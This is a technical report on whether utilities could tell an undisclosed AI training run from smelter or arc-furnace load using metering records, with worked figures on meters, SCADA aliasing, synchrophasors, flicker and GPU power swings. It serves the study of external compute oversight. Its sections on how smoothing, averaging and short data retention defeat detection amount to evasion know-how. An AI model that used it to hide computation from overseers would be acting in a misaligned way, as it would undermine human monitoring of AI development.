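# Telling AI training from smelter and arc-furnace load in utility metering data

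## The question and the three kinds of load

Aluminum smelters and steel mills can use as much electricity as a city, and utilities build high-voltage lines and substations to serve a single plant. When the plant closes, the lines and substation usually stay. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) need connections of the same size, and new ones can be slow to arrive. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for major grid upgrades at five to ten years. Some developers therefore buy the old plants.

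One of these plants was the Century Aluminum smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, which the company closed in 2022 because of high energy prices. It left a grid connection that could supply about 480 megawatts (MW), according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026). TeraWulf, a data-center developer, bought the site in February 2026 and in July announced a 20-year lease to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under the energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) filed with the state, the new load may reach 482 MW and will be supplied through five 161-kilovolt circuits. The regional wholesale market still lists the connection as "BREC.Century", after the smelter's owner. The site holds no AI chips yet. TeraWulf has announced that it plans to bring the buildings into service between late 2027 and mid-2028.

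Steel sites attract the same interest. *Developer proposes hyperscale data center at former Eastern Kentucky steel mill* (Niemeyer, 2026) reported a plan for a data center at the old AK Steel works that would use the equivalent of more than a tenth of Kentucky's summer electricity output. A computing company already occupies a former mill site in Midland, Pennsylvania. *From steel to silicon* (Mewawalla), an operator's promotional account, gives the existing power lines and substations as a reason for choosing that site.

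Suppose a smaller site of this kind, with a 100 MW connection, is already running AI chips on the lines that once fed a smelter or a steel furnace, and nobody has told the utility what the chips are doing. The utility might see from its own records that something had changed. It would be harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model, serving an existing one to users or doing some other work, and proposals to find hidden AI sites by their power use depend on making that distinction.

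The utility at Hawesville has a contract with a data center, so it knows who its customer is. The contract lets utility staff enter the substation and metering areas but not the data center itself. An engineer who wanted to check what the data center was doing without asking would have to infer it from the electricity it draws.

### Power, energy and load shape

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) for large loads. Energy is the total used over a period. A site that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours.

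Past training runs show the difference between energy and power. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 1,290 megawatt-hours over about 14.8 days on 10,000 chips, an average of only 3.6 MW. A 100 MW site could use the same energy in thirteen hours. The estimate for GPT-4, its successor, is more than 50,000 megawatt-hours, which would take the 100 MW site about three weeks at full power. (Both are outside estimates; OpenAI does not publish the figures.) You cannot tell from a monthly energy total whether a site drew low power for a long time or high power for a short time.

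Load shape can distinguish them. It is how a customer's power draw varies over time, from milliseconds to seasons. If one customer draws a constant 80 MW and another jumps between 60 and 100 MW every second, spending equal time at each level, both use 20 megawatt-hours in fifteen minutes. A billing meter that stores one total per quarter-hour would hold identical entries for the two, although their load shapes differ at the scale of a second.

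Utilities often use two summary measures, load factor and ramp. The load factor is a customer's average power divided by its peak power over the same period. A perfectly flat load has a load factor of 1, and a plant that peaks at 100 MW but averages 50 MW has one of 0.5. The result depends on the time resolution of the measurements. The jumping customer above has a load factor of 0.8 if the instrument records the 100 MW peaks, but 1 if it reports only quarter-hour averages. A ramp is a change in power over time, measured in megawatts per minute or per second. Its size matters to grid operators because power stations have to adjust their output to match it.

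The grid connection point is where the customer's site joins the utility's network and where the utility measures the load. The Hawesville contract calls it the "Delivery Point" and locates it where the customer's own conductors meet the five incoming circuits. The customer's side may include chips, cooling plant, transformers and batteries, but the utility measures only their combined load. At Hawesville, the lease that TeraWulf announced covers about 401 MW of computing load under the 482 MW ceiling, so up to a sixth of the power could go to cooling, losses and other equipment whose draw need not follow that of the chips. The connection voltage does little to distinguish a data center from a smelter, since Chen and colleagues give 115 to 230 kilovolts as the usual range for American data centers above 100 MW, and the smelter's lines run at 161 kilovolts.

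### Three loads for the same connection

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. Thousands of chips divide the work. In each training step, every chip computes its share, and then all of them exchange results before the next step can begin. Chips generally draw more power while computing than while exchanging results, so the whole hall's power draw rises and falls with each step. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, explain why this is unusual by comparing it with air conditioning. A heatwave makes all of a city's air conditioners work harder, but their compressors switch on and off at different moments, so the second-to-second changes largely cancel. Over days, the training load looks level because the owner of expensive chips wants them busy around the clock. Checkpoints,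 the periodic saves of the model's state, interrupt the pattern, and chips may be partly idle during them.

A smelter makes aluminum by passing direct current through cells that contain aluminum oxide dissolved in molten salt. The current splits the oxide, and liquid metal collects at the bottom of the cell. A potline is a row of these cells, often hundreds of them, connected in series so that the same current passes through every one. Operators hold that current constant day and night, partly because it also keeps the salt molten, so a potline's load is among the flattest in industry. If the power stays off for some hours, the cells begin to freeze, and restarting a frozen potline is slow and expensive.

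An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel with an electric arc, a sustained discharge like a welder's but far larger, that jumps between graphite electrodes and the metal. Each batch, called a heat, takes roughly an hour from charging the scrap to tapping the liquid steel. Early in the heat, solid pieces shift and collapse beneath the electrodes, so the arc changes length, goes out and restrikes, and the power fluctuates many times a second. The arc steadies once a pool of liquid has formed. Between heats the furnace draws very little power. Its load therefore cycles slowly on and off, with fast, irregular fluctuations during each "on" period. Some steelworks used coke-burning blast furnaces and had no arc furnace, so an engineer can't infer what load the utility was used to from the phrase "former steel mill" alone.

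Bashir and colleagues class smelters as slow-moving loads that run all the time and lack the second-by-second volatility of AI training. They also report that an official of Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, likened AI data centers to steel mills for their "very fast, very large ramps". Both comparisons can be right, and if so, whether training can be identified in metering data depends on the kind of site that hosts it. Chips that replaced a smelter's potline would turn a flat load into a fluctuating one, while chips that replaced an arc furnace would take over a connection where the utility already expected disturbances. Bashir and colleagues also hold that no traditional industrial load swings in internal synchrony on a scale of milliseconds. But an arc furnace also changes its power draw quickly, so speed alone probably won't distinguish training from it. Regularity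 might, because training iterations repeat while scrap collapses in the furnace at irregular intervals.

### What counts as a signature

A signature is a feature of the load shape that distinguishes AI training from smelters and arc furnaces often enough for someone to act on it.

Even a very large load from AI chips may not come from training. In Gibraltar, Michigan, the developer Raeden wants to put a data center in the former McLouth Steel complex, and the City of Gibraltar's *Gibraltar Economic Impact* (2026) bases its figures on a 100 MW facility. According to Hoodline's *Rust-Belt Relic To 100-Megawatt AI Hub* (2026), the filings describe it as an "inference" data center, one that runs finished models for users and does not train new ones. (The city has since passed a moratorium on data centers, as Planet Detroit reported in March 2026.) If the site were built as described, its utility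 would register a very large load from AI chips, but no one would be training a model there. Bashir and colleagues expect inference load to rise and fall smoothly over hours as it follows users through the day. Size can narrow the list of candidates, but a 100 MW load could still come from a smelter, a steelworks, a training run, an inference center or a bitcoin mine.

"Often enough" depends on error rates and on how rare the target is. Suppose ten of a thousand large industrial connections secretly house training runs. Some feature of the load shape appears at nine of those ten and, for unrelated reasons, at one in twenty of the other 990. An analyst who flagged every site with the feature would flag nine training sites and about fifty others, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. If the feature appeared at only one in a thousand of the other sites, about nine flags in ten would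 be correct. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare target. A feature can be present in nearly every training run and still be a poor signature if enough arc furnaces have it too.

The accuracy required depends on the action a flag would trigger. If one flag in six is correct, that may justify phoning the customer or having an engineer spend an hour on more detailed data, but it would hardly justify cutting off a steelworks or sending inspectors with a warrant. The same feature can therefore be a usable signature for a utility's planning department but not for a government that must defend its accusation in public.

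A utility that has served a site for decades can also compare this year's load shape with earlier ones, which is easier than classifying the load of an unfamiliar site. From that comparison, it can detect a change of occupant or equipment more readily than it can determine what the new equipment is doing.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that a utility would notice a training run in an old smelter or mill rests on five premises, and it needs all of them:

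1. Training makes synchronized power swings, large enough to appear in the load of the whole site.
2. The utility's instruments record those swings at the grid connection point.
3. The swings differ from the load of the host industry.
4. Some trace of them survives smoothing, which covers any method of reducing the power swings that reach the connection point.
5. Someone looks at the records and knows what to look for.

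Any of the five can fail while the others hold. The swings may never arise if the hall runs many small, unrelated jobs whose ups and downs cancel, as the air conditioners' do, or if engineers find a way to run one large job without its machines pausing together. The records may miss the swings, as the fifteen-minute meter did in the example of the two customers. Faster instruments exist, but a utility may not have one at this connection or may not keep the data.

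The third premise can fail in two ways. An analyst may mistake the swings for those of a furnace, or a real furnace may still be running next door, so that the connection point carries the sum of both. Even an operator with nothing to hide has reasons to smooth the swings with batteries or software controls. Swings wear out equipment and can disturb the neighbors, and the Hawesville contract makes the customer pay to fix any disturbance it causes. Smoothing removes the pattern that an investigator would hope to find.

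The last premise is that utilities watch for things that damage their networks or affect their bills. Under the Hawesville contract, the power supplier Big Rivers must determine the source of harmful disturbances, including excessive distortion of the current and unequal loading of the three wires that carry it. An engineer can do that job thoroughly without asking which computation caused the problem.

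The premises also affect one another. Large, rough swings in load easily satisfy the first. They also give a utility reason to install faster instruments and study the recordings, which strengthens the second and fifth, and to insist on batteries, which weakens the fourth. A site whose swings are too mild to cause trouble may keep its pattern intact, but in records that no one has a reason to examine.

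## What utility instruments record, and how often

A utility's instruments may measure a customer's load thousands of times a second and still leave no usable record of a training run, because they store far less than they measure. This section tests each instrument against the same hypothetical load. Suppose the 100 MW site draws power that rises and falls smoothly between 50 and 100 MW once every two seconds, or at 0.5 hertz (Hz), averaging 75 MW. Occasionally, a checkpoint also pulls the load 60 MW below that average for 30 seconds.

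Many of the rates and storage times below come from detailed rules on recording equipment published by ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs the grid for most of that state. These rules show what an American grid operator can require, but utilities outside ERCOT's territory, including the one serving Hawesville, may have less data.

### Interval meters and the effect of averaging

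The billing meter at the grid connection point multiplies voltage by current many times a second but stores only the total energy for each interval, often 15 minutes, which gives the average power. Utilities usually keep these totals for years because customers dispute bills. Billing software routinely checks them for gaps or implausible values. Engineers rarely look at one customer's series unless they have a complaint to settle or a forecast to prepare.

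Averaging wipes out fast swings almost completely, and a short derivation shows by how much. Write the load as

P(t) = P₀ + A sin(2πft + φ)

where P₀ is the average level, A is the amplitude (half the distance from trough to peak), f is the frequency, and φ is the point in the cycle at which the metering interval begins. The average over a window of length W is

P₀ + A × [cos φ − cos(2πfW + φ)] / (2πfW)

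Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the reading can differ from P₀ by at most A/(πfW), or 1/(πfW) of the swing's amplitude. Complete cycles cancel out, so only the unfinished cycle at the end of the window contributes, and its effect shrinks as the window grows.

In the example A is 25 MW, f is 0.5 Hz and W is 900 seconds, so πfW is about 1,414 and the swings change the reading by at most about 18 kilowatts (kW). If exactly 450 swings fit into the interval, the reading doesn't change at all. Swings with square edges, which are closer to what a computing hall produces, raise the limit only to about 28 kW. A good billing meter may err by 0.2 percent, which is 150 kW at this load, so no analysis could recover the swings from the billing data.

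Slower events show up more clearly in 15-minute readings. The 30-second checkpoint dip removes half a megawatt-hour, which lowers a 15-minute reading by 2 MW, more than a hundred times as much as the swings can change it. A dip that straddles two intervals divides its 2 MW between them. If checkpoints came every 20 minutes, three of every four readings would contain a dip, and the billing record would show a pattern that repeats every hour. But 2 MW is less than 3 percent of this load. Cooling equipment that switches on and off could easily produce steps of that size, also at regular times, so the dips are weak evidence by themselves.

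### SCADA and aliasing

SCADA, the control room's telemetry, collects power, voltage and switch positions from substations every few seconds. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024), which sets out a revision of the Texas recording rules, gives the interval as 4 to 10 seconds and calls that too coarse for investigating how power plants respond to faults. Operators watch SCADA live, and alarms sound when a line overloads or a voltage goes outside its limits. Utilities then store the values in a database, commonly for months or years. To save space, many of these databases save a new value only if it differs from the last saved one by a set margin.

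A SCADA value is closer to a snapshot than to an average. The measuring device may smooth the load over a second or so, but one second of smoothing leaves about 64 percent of a 0.5 Hz swing, according to the averaging formula sin(πfW)/(πfW), where f is the swing's frequency and W is the averaging time. The record therefore largely preserves the size of the swing but not its frequency, because it can follow a swing only if it holds more than two readings per cycle. Readings 4 seconds apart can follow only swings that take longer than 8 seconds, and readings 10 seconds apart only those that take longer than 20. Faster swings appear in the record as false patterns, an effect called aliasing.

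The table gives seven successive readings, in megawatts, of a load that swings between 50 and 100 MW. For simplicity, it ignores any smoothing by the device.

| Reading | Swing every 2.0 s, readings exactly 4 s apart | Swing every 2.2 s, readings exactly 4 s apart | Swing every 2.0 s, readings 4.1 to 5.3 s apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 52 | 95 |
| 3 | 75 | 56 | 99 |
| 4 | 75 | 82 | 51 |
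| 5 | 75 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | 75 | 89 | 67 |
| 7 | 75 | 61 | 60 |

If readings come exactly 4 seconds apart and the load swings on an exact 2-second cycle, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the load looks as steady as a potline. If the cycle lasts 2.2 seconds, the readings show a slow 22-second wave that isn't in the actual load. Real telemetry readings are rarely evenly spaced, and uneven gaps make the same regular swing look like scatter.

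The scatter is still useful. A day of readings 4 seconds apart contains 21,600 values, and an engineer could tell from their spread that the load ranges between roughly 50 and 100 MW and moves faster than the telemetry can follow. That would be a striking change at a site that used to house a smelter. But an arc furnace also produces wide scatter, and SCADA loses the regularity that might distinguish training from a furnace.

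### Synchrophasor units

A synchrophasor unit reports the size and timing of the voltage and current waves many times a second. It stamps each report with satellite time, so engineers can compare measurements taken at the same instant hundreds of kilometers apart. The Texas revision requires continuous recording with at least 30 reports a second, each computed from at least 960 raw samples a second. At that rate the example swing gets 60 reports per cycle, enough to show its period, its amplitude, and whether it has flat tops or sharp edges. The unit's averaging hardly affects a swing this slow. A window of three grid cycles, a twentieth of a second, preserves 99.9 percent of the amplitude of a swing at 0.5 Hz, but only 64 percent at 10 Hz.

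Measurements from a working grid support the calculation. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents on how data centers behave on the grid, describes an analysis by Dominion, the main electric utility in Virginia. Dominion's engineers had noticed what looked like power swings after an outage and suspected that the grid was unstable. About a year of synchrophasor data showed that the cause was data-center computing work that cycled at roughly 0.40 Hz, which is close to the frequency in the example. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports Dominion's work at second hand.

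Shah and Sharma, in *Interconnection and Integration of Large Loads*, list 0.1 to 0.5 Hz as the band in which distant groups of generators swing against each other through the transmission network. Grid engineers already watch that band, so they are more likely to notice a training run whose power draw oscillates within it. They will probably suspect grid instability before they consider the customer's computers.

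Synchrophasor units can in theory follow swings up to 15 Hz at 30 reports a second, and up to 30 Hz at 60 reports a second. According to Cheerla, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, considers both rates too low for the upper part of the range below the grid's own 60 Hz and suggests 120 or 240 reports a second for better accuracy. The ordinary rates are easily fast enough to capture the main rhythm of a training iteration lasting a second or two, but they may miss faster changes within it.

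Even a perfect record of voltage and current may not be enough to determine why a facility's load changed. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a drop in computing work and a transfer of equipment to backup power can produce identical readings at the grid connection point when the facility is in steady operation and its power demand does not depend on voltage. Four-fifths of the equipment connected at full demand looks the same as all of it connected at four-fifths demand. A recorder may be able to tell the two causes apart in the first moments after a disturbance, if it is fast enough and the drop is large compared with the measurement noise. A 60 MW dip in the example could therefore be a checkpoint or a block of servers that moved to batteries for half a minute.

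Most synchrophasor units are at power plants and major substations, and a large customer's connection does not automatically have one. The Texas revision lets ERCOT require a unit at any site whose demand reaches 75 MW, and the utility then has two years to install it. The 100 MW site is large enough, but it would get a unit only if ERCOT required one. The revision also requires disturbance recorders to keep a rolling ten days of data in the substation, and new recorders must also work as synchrophasor units. Ten days of data would cover 432,000 cycles of the example swing.

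Some utilities run software that searches the incoming reports for oscillations, while others store the data and examine it after an event. Shah and Sharma write that suitable monitoring and detection tools are still needed for large loads. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) finds that grid operators lack "assured digital visibility" of how these loads behave.

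### Power-quality monitors and the flicker meter

A power-quality monitor samples the voltage and current waveforms thousands of times a second and computes how far they depart from a pure sine wave. Utilities tend to install one permanently where a customer is known to disturb the network, as an arc furnace does, and to use a portable one after a complaint. Software compares the results with limits and writes reports, so an engineer usually sees only the violations.

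How much of a training swing shows up in the record depends on which values the utility keeps. The international measurement standard IEC 61000-4-30 starts with windows of about a fifth of a second and combines them into values for 3 seconds, 10 minutes and 2 hours. By the averaging formula, a 0.5 Hz swing keeps 98 percent of its size in the fifth-of-a-second values, 21 percent in the 3-second values and about a tenth of a percent in the 10-minute values. Routine archives often hold only the 10-minute values, plus full waveforms for the moments when the voltage dipped or spiked. If the utility also stores the highest and lowest power within each ten minutes, the record would repeatedly show the full range from 50 to 100 MW, but again not the rhythm of the swings.

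Harmonics readings do not capture the rhythm of the load's swings either. Harmonics are distortions at multiples of the grid frequency, and the monitor measures them over windows of a fifth of a second, which separate frequencies only in steps of 5 Hz. A load that swings at 0.5 Hz adds small components at 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, which the monitor merges with the 60 Hz wave. Harmonics depend mainly on the power electronics that draw the customer's current.

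Flicker is the quantity most closely linked to fluctuating loads. When a load changes quickly it moves the local voltage, and lamps on the same network brighten and dim. The flicker meter, which most power-quality monitors include, imitates a person sitting under an old-fashioned incandescent bulb:

1. It extracts the slow rise and fall of the voltage from the 60 Hz wave.
2. It weights each frequency of that rise and fall by how noticeable the resulting flicker is to the eye. The weighting peaks at about 8.8 Hz.
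3. It squares the result and smooths it over about a third of a second, which gives a running measure of how visible the flicker is. A value of 1 means that a typical viewer would just notice it.
4. Over ten minutes it ranks these values and combines the levels that the flicker exceeded for 0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 50 percent of the time into one number, the short-term severity or Pst.

The standard formula for the last step is

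Pst = √(0.0314 P₀.₁ + 0.0525 P₁ + 0.0657 P₃ + 0.28 P₁₀ + 0.08 P₅₀)

where each P is one of those levels. A Pst of 1 marks the point at which people generally begin to find the flicker irritating. Utilities also use a two-hour figure, Plt. In the power quality policy of Southern Company, which owns utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, Plt is the cube root of the average of twelve cubed Pst values, so one bad ten-minute period weighs heavily.

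Flicker measurements give little weight to slow voltage swings. A smooth swing at 0.5 Hz has to be about eight times as deep as one at 8.8 Hz to cause equally visible flicker. For square-edged swings the ratio is only about two and a half, because sharp steps contain higher frequencies.

A flickermeter measures changes in voltage, which a training swing may hardly affect. The relative change is roughly (R ΔP + X ΔQ)/V², where ΔP is the swing in ordinary (active) power, ΔQ is the swing in reactive power, V is the line voltage, and R and X are the resistance and reactance of the network that feeds the site. On high-voltage networks X is much larger than R. If R is one-tenth of X and the connection is strong, with a short-circuit capacity of 5,000 megavolt-amperes (a measure of how firmly the network holds its voltage), a 50 MW swing in active power moves the voltage by about 0.1 percent. A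 reactive swing of the same size moves it by about 1 percent. A smooth 0.5 Hz voltage swing becomes noticeable as flicker only at around 2.5 percent. Modern server power supplies draw little reactive power, so a 50 MW training swing at that frequency would probably leave Pst, the short-term flicker index, close to its background level. An arc furnace would raise Pst because it has large reactive swings at several hertz. A low Pst at an old furnace site would suggest that the furnace had gone, but it would not identify the load that replaced it.

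Utilities may soon measure the power swings themselves. Southern Company (2026) takes the traditional approach of limiting the voltage fluctuation that a customer's disturbing loads may cause. For large loads, Cheerla reports, it now also caps the swings in active power within each 0.1 Hz step of frequency. The cap is 10 MW per step from 0.1 Hz to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW per step from there to 55 Hz. The example load, with an amplitude of 25 MW at 0.5 Hz, would exceed the 10 MW limit. To check compliance, the utility needs at least 10 seconds of unbroken data to separate frequencies 0.1 Hz apart, and more than 110 values a second to reach 55 Hz, which is faster than an ordinary synchrophasor unit reports. A utility that enforces such a cap would have an instrument that could capture a training run and a reason to examine the data.

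### Fault recorders

A fault recorder saves the fast waveform only when a disturbance triggers it. ERCOT's *Disturbance Monitoring and System Protection* (2026), in force since August, requires at least 16 samples per grid cycle, or 960 a second. The record must begin at least two cycles before the trigger and last at least 60 cycles, which is one second. The Electric Power Research Institute's *IEEE 2800 and PRC 028 DME Requirements for IBRs* (2024) gives a stricter standard for solar and wind plants, with 64 samples per cycle for two seconds. These records are very detailed but too short to show that a load swing repeats. If a swing takes two seconds, for example, a one-second record covers half of it and a two-second record covers it only once.

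A training run would also rarely start the recorder. The Texas triggers include a voltage below 85 percent of normal for two cycles and a current above the equipment's emergency rating. A power swing that stays within the site's contracted power and moves the voltage by 0.1 percent would meet neither condition. Lightning on a nearby line might start the recorder, but the recording would then show the site's reaction to the fault rather than its ordinary load shape.

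The slower, continuous part of the instrument is more useful. The Texas rules call it dynamic disturbance recording and require at least 30 values a second, stored either continuously or for at least three minutes after a trigger. Three minutes would contain 90 cycles of the example swing, enough to establish its rhythm. Texas also requires new equipment of this kind to work as a synchrophasor unit, so the distinction between the two instruments is disappearing there.

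ERCOT requires owners to keep fault records for 20 days, or 10 if the equipment dates from before June 2024, and to hand them over within seven days of a request. Owners must keep any requested record for three years. People seldom read these files except to explain a disturbance, and requested files are sometimes missing. In 2024 ERCOT complained of an "unacceptable number" of requests that failed because owners had not maintained the equipment or checked that it worked. In other cases, badly chosen triggers meant that nothing was recorded.

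Fault recorders usually protect lines and power plants, so a customer's connection may not have one. ERCOT may require a site of 75 MW or more to install one within 18 months. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes a draft national standard that would require fault and dynamic disturbance recorders on all three phases at the grid side of every computing site of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, with the data available on request. The draft follows a NERC alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), that asked utilities to install such recorders voluntarily. NERC's board adopted its first standards for computing loads on 26 October 2026, but Cheerla notes that they are not yet enforceable. They would cover Hawesville, but a former smelter would not be on the list of computing sites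 if its new owner had told the utility nothing.

### Which records could hold the evidence

The table applies the example load to the records a utility would normally keep. Where no Texas rule sets a storage time, the table lists typical practice, which varies by utility.

| Instrument | The 0.5 Hz swing of 50 MW | The 30-second checkpoint dip | Usual storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval meter, 15 minutes | At most 18 kW either way | One reading 2 MW lower | Years |
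| SCADA, 4 to 10 seconds | Most of the size, no rhythm | Three to eight low readings | Months or years, often thinned |
| Synchrophasor unit, 30 reports a second | Size, rhythm and shape | 900 low reports | Ten days in local storage in Texas |
| Power-quality monitor, 10-minute averages | At most 27 kW either way | One value 3 MW lower | Varies |
| Fault recorder, triggered part | Half a cycle, if something else triggers it | Usually nothing | 10 or 20 days in Texas |

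Only a continuous record with many values per swing cycle can show that a load swing repeats with machine-like regularity. Such a record can come from a synchrophasor unit, the continuous part of a fault recorder, or a power-quality monitor whose owner keeps the fifth-of-a-second values. Slower records, which the utility almost certainly has, can support the weaker claim that a once-steady site's load has begun to fluctuate.

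The instruments already installed depend on the type of site. A steelworks with an arc furnace is likely to have a permanent power-quality monitor, because the utility needed to enforce flicker limits. A smelter potline draws a flat load, so the utility had less reason to install a fast-sampling instrument. The potline's connection may therefore have only a billing meter and SCADA, even though a training run would stand out most there.

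Storage time is the other constraint. A GPT-4-sized run would last about three weeks at this site, so a ten-day buffer would overwrite the first half of the data before the run ended. Unless someone had copied the data in time, an investigator arriving two months later would find only billing totals and some downsampled telemetry.

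## The power pattern of a large training run

The example load in the previous section swung by 50 MW every two seconds and occasionally dropped 60 MW below its average for half a minute. A real run at a 100 MW site could come close to those swings but probably not to those drops. The swings begin in the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and reach the grid connection point only if tens of thousands of GPUs change their power draw together.

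### One iteration

An iteration has four steps:

1. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of the training examples through the model to get predictions.
2. In the backward pass, it compares the predictions with the correct answers and works back through the model to compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the correction that one of the model's numbers needs.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients over the network and add them up, an operation engineers call an all-reduce.
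4. Every GPU applies the same corrections, and the next iteration begins.

During the forward and backward passes, the GPU's arithmetic units are almost fully busy and its power draw is close to the rated maximum. During the exchange, those units mostly wait for data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the draw can then fall close to its idle level. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an NVIDIA H100, a common training GPU, loses about 80 percent of its power draw almost instantly. That would take a 700-watt chip down to 140 watts, which is still above the 72.5 watts measured for an idle H100 in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026).

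Power also varies within the high-power part of the iteration. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples and follows the same four steps. The forward pass showed up as a short burst of high power. The backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more, because a typical layer of the model needs two large matrix multiplications in the backward pass and only one in the forward pass. Many runs repeat both passes several times before each exchange, so one iteration can contain several small humps and then a deeper trough.

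The time between troughs depends on the model and the size of the job. Choukse and colleagues give a range from about a second to tens of seconds.

### Why the swings add up

The exchange can't finish until every GPU has delivered its gradients, so a GPU that finishes computing early waits for the slowest one.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta in which engineers changed the power limit of a single server in a training job. Slowing that server also lowered the power draw of the others, because they spent more time waiting for it.

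A short calculation shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose a site has 50,000 GPUs, and each alternates between 1,000 and 200 watts, spending equal time at each level. Each GPU's power has a standard deviation of 400 watts. If the GPUs were independent, like the air conditioners in a city, the standard deviation of the total would grow with the square root of their number:

0.4 kW × √50,000 ≈ 89 kW

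If they all switch together, it grows with the number itself:

0.4 kW × 50,000 = 20 MW

The synchronized total swings by 40 MW from trough to peak. The independent total hardly moves.

Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four H100 GPUs each. The standard deviation of the servers' combined power rose in proportion to their number, growing about eightfold from 2 servers to 16. If the servers' power had varied independently, it would have grown by a factor of 2.8. The result fits the lockstep account, but it is not a clean test because the standard deviation covers the whole session, including start-up and pauses to evaluate the model, and 64 GPUs are very few compared with a large run.

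Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks at Meta were milliseconds apart, even in a single synchronized job. If the timing errors had a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the total load would keep more than 99.9 percent of a swing at 0.5 Hz, 82 percent at 10 Hz and only 17 percent at 30 Hz. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla reports that server power supplies limit changes in a whole facility's load to a timescale of roughly 50 milliseconds. Both effects smooth abrupt changes in load but leave the iteration rhythm intact.

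### From the chips to the grid connection point

When GPU power drops by 80 percent, the site's power drops by a smaller percentage, because much of the site's equipment draws power that does not rise and fall with each training iteration. Meta's cluster has about 83,000 GPUs of a newer type, the GB200, which engineers eventually limited to 1,020 watts each. Together they can draw about 85 MW of the 150 MW budgeted for computing equipment. Meta also planned 0.3 MW for cooling at each of the site's 60 main switchboards, or 18 MW. The GPUs therefore account for about half of the 168 MW total.

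At a 100 MW site with the same proportions, the GPUs would draw 50 MW at full power. If the power draw of every GPU fell by 80 percent, the site's load would drop by about 40 MW, to 60 MW. The drop could be somewhat larger, because power conversion losses shrink when the GPUs draw less, and other parts of the server may also be less active.

Cooling equipment mostly responds to heat that has built up in metal and water over minutes, so its power doesn't track a two-second iteration. It follows the weather more closely, and Meta recorded higher cooling power in the northern summer. This steady load raises the site's average power without changing the swing that a utility instrument would record in megawatts. In the example, the 40 MW swing is 80 percent of the GPUs' peak power and 40 percent of the site's. If a hot climate added 20 MW of chillers, the same swing would be 33 percent of the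 site's peak, and the load factor would be slightly higher.

*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) puts the servers' share of a data center's electricity at 60 to 90 percent. If the servers' power halved during the exchange, the site's load would fall by 30 to 45 percent. The paper also cites reports of swings between 10 and 100 percent of rated load. Servers alone might swing that much, but a whole site with its cooling running hardly could.

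Some sources claim that a site can also draw more than its rated power. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes Drew Baglino, whose company develops equipment for managing power fluctuations, as saying that a 1-gigawatt facility might draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. GPUs do exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds at a time. But Choukse and colleagues write that designers usually have the rack's power supplies absorb these peaks, so a 50 percent overshoot is more believable for a chip than for a grid connection.

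### The measured spectrum

Choukse and colleagues published the best-known public power trace of a large run, recorded from a production training job on racks of H100s. They broke it down by frequency and found its energy concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles lasting from five seconds to a third of a second. This band includes the 0.40 Hz rhythm that Dominion's engineers found in Virginia and the oscillations near 1 Hz that, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), grid disturbance reports have linked to AI data centers.

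The width of the band does not mean that a training run has no definite rhythm. A load that jumps between two levels contains its basic frequency and also whole-number multiples of it. Krajacic and colleagues give the standard formula for the amplitude at each multiple h:

A = (4P/πh) × |sin(πhD)|

P is half the difference between peak and trough power, and D is the fraction of the iteration spent at high power. The table applies the formula to the 100 MW site, whose load jumps between 100 and 60 MW in a two-second iteration.

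| Share of iteration spent in the exchange | Average load | Amplitude at 0.5 Hz | At 1 Hz | At 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 MW | 25 MW | 0 | 8 MW |
| 25% | 90 MW | 18 MW | 13 MW | 6 MW |
| 5% | 98 MW | 4 MW | 4 MW | 4 MW |

A short exchange weakens the basic rhythm and spreads the energy over many evenly spaced frequencies. Choukse and colleagues write that GPUs spend most of the training time computing, so real runs probably resemble the lower rows more than the first. A single repeating iteration could fill most of the 0.2 to 3 Hz band with peaks at its own frequency and multiples of it.

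The size of the swings is less well supported than their frequency. Choukse and colleagues write that swings "can amount to tens or hundreds of megawatts" at scale, but they are describing what large jobs can do, not reporting a measurement from a particular site. Vercellino and colleagues point out that the published trace covers only a few minutes and is normalized, so it shows relative power but not megawatts. Still, if the GPUs stay in step, the swings should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the job, and a site that gives 100 MW to one job should produce swings in the tens of megawatts. Hundreds of megawatts would need a site several times larger.

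### Measured and modeled traces

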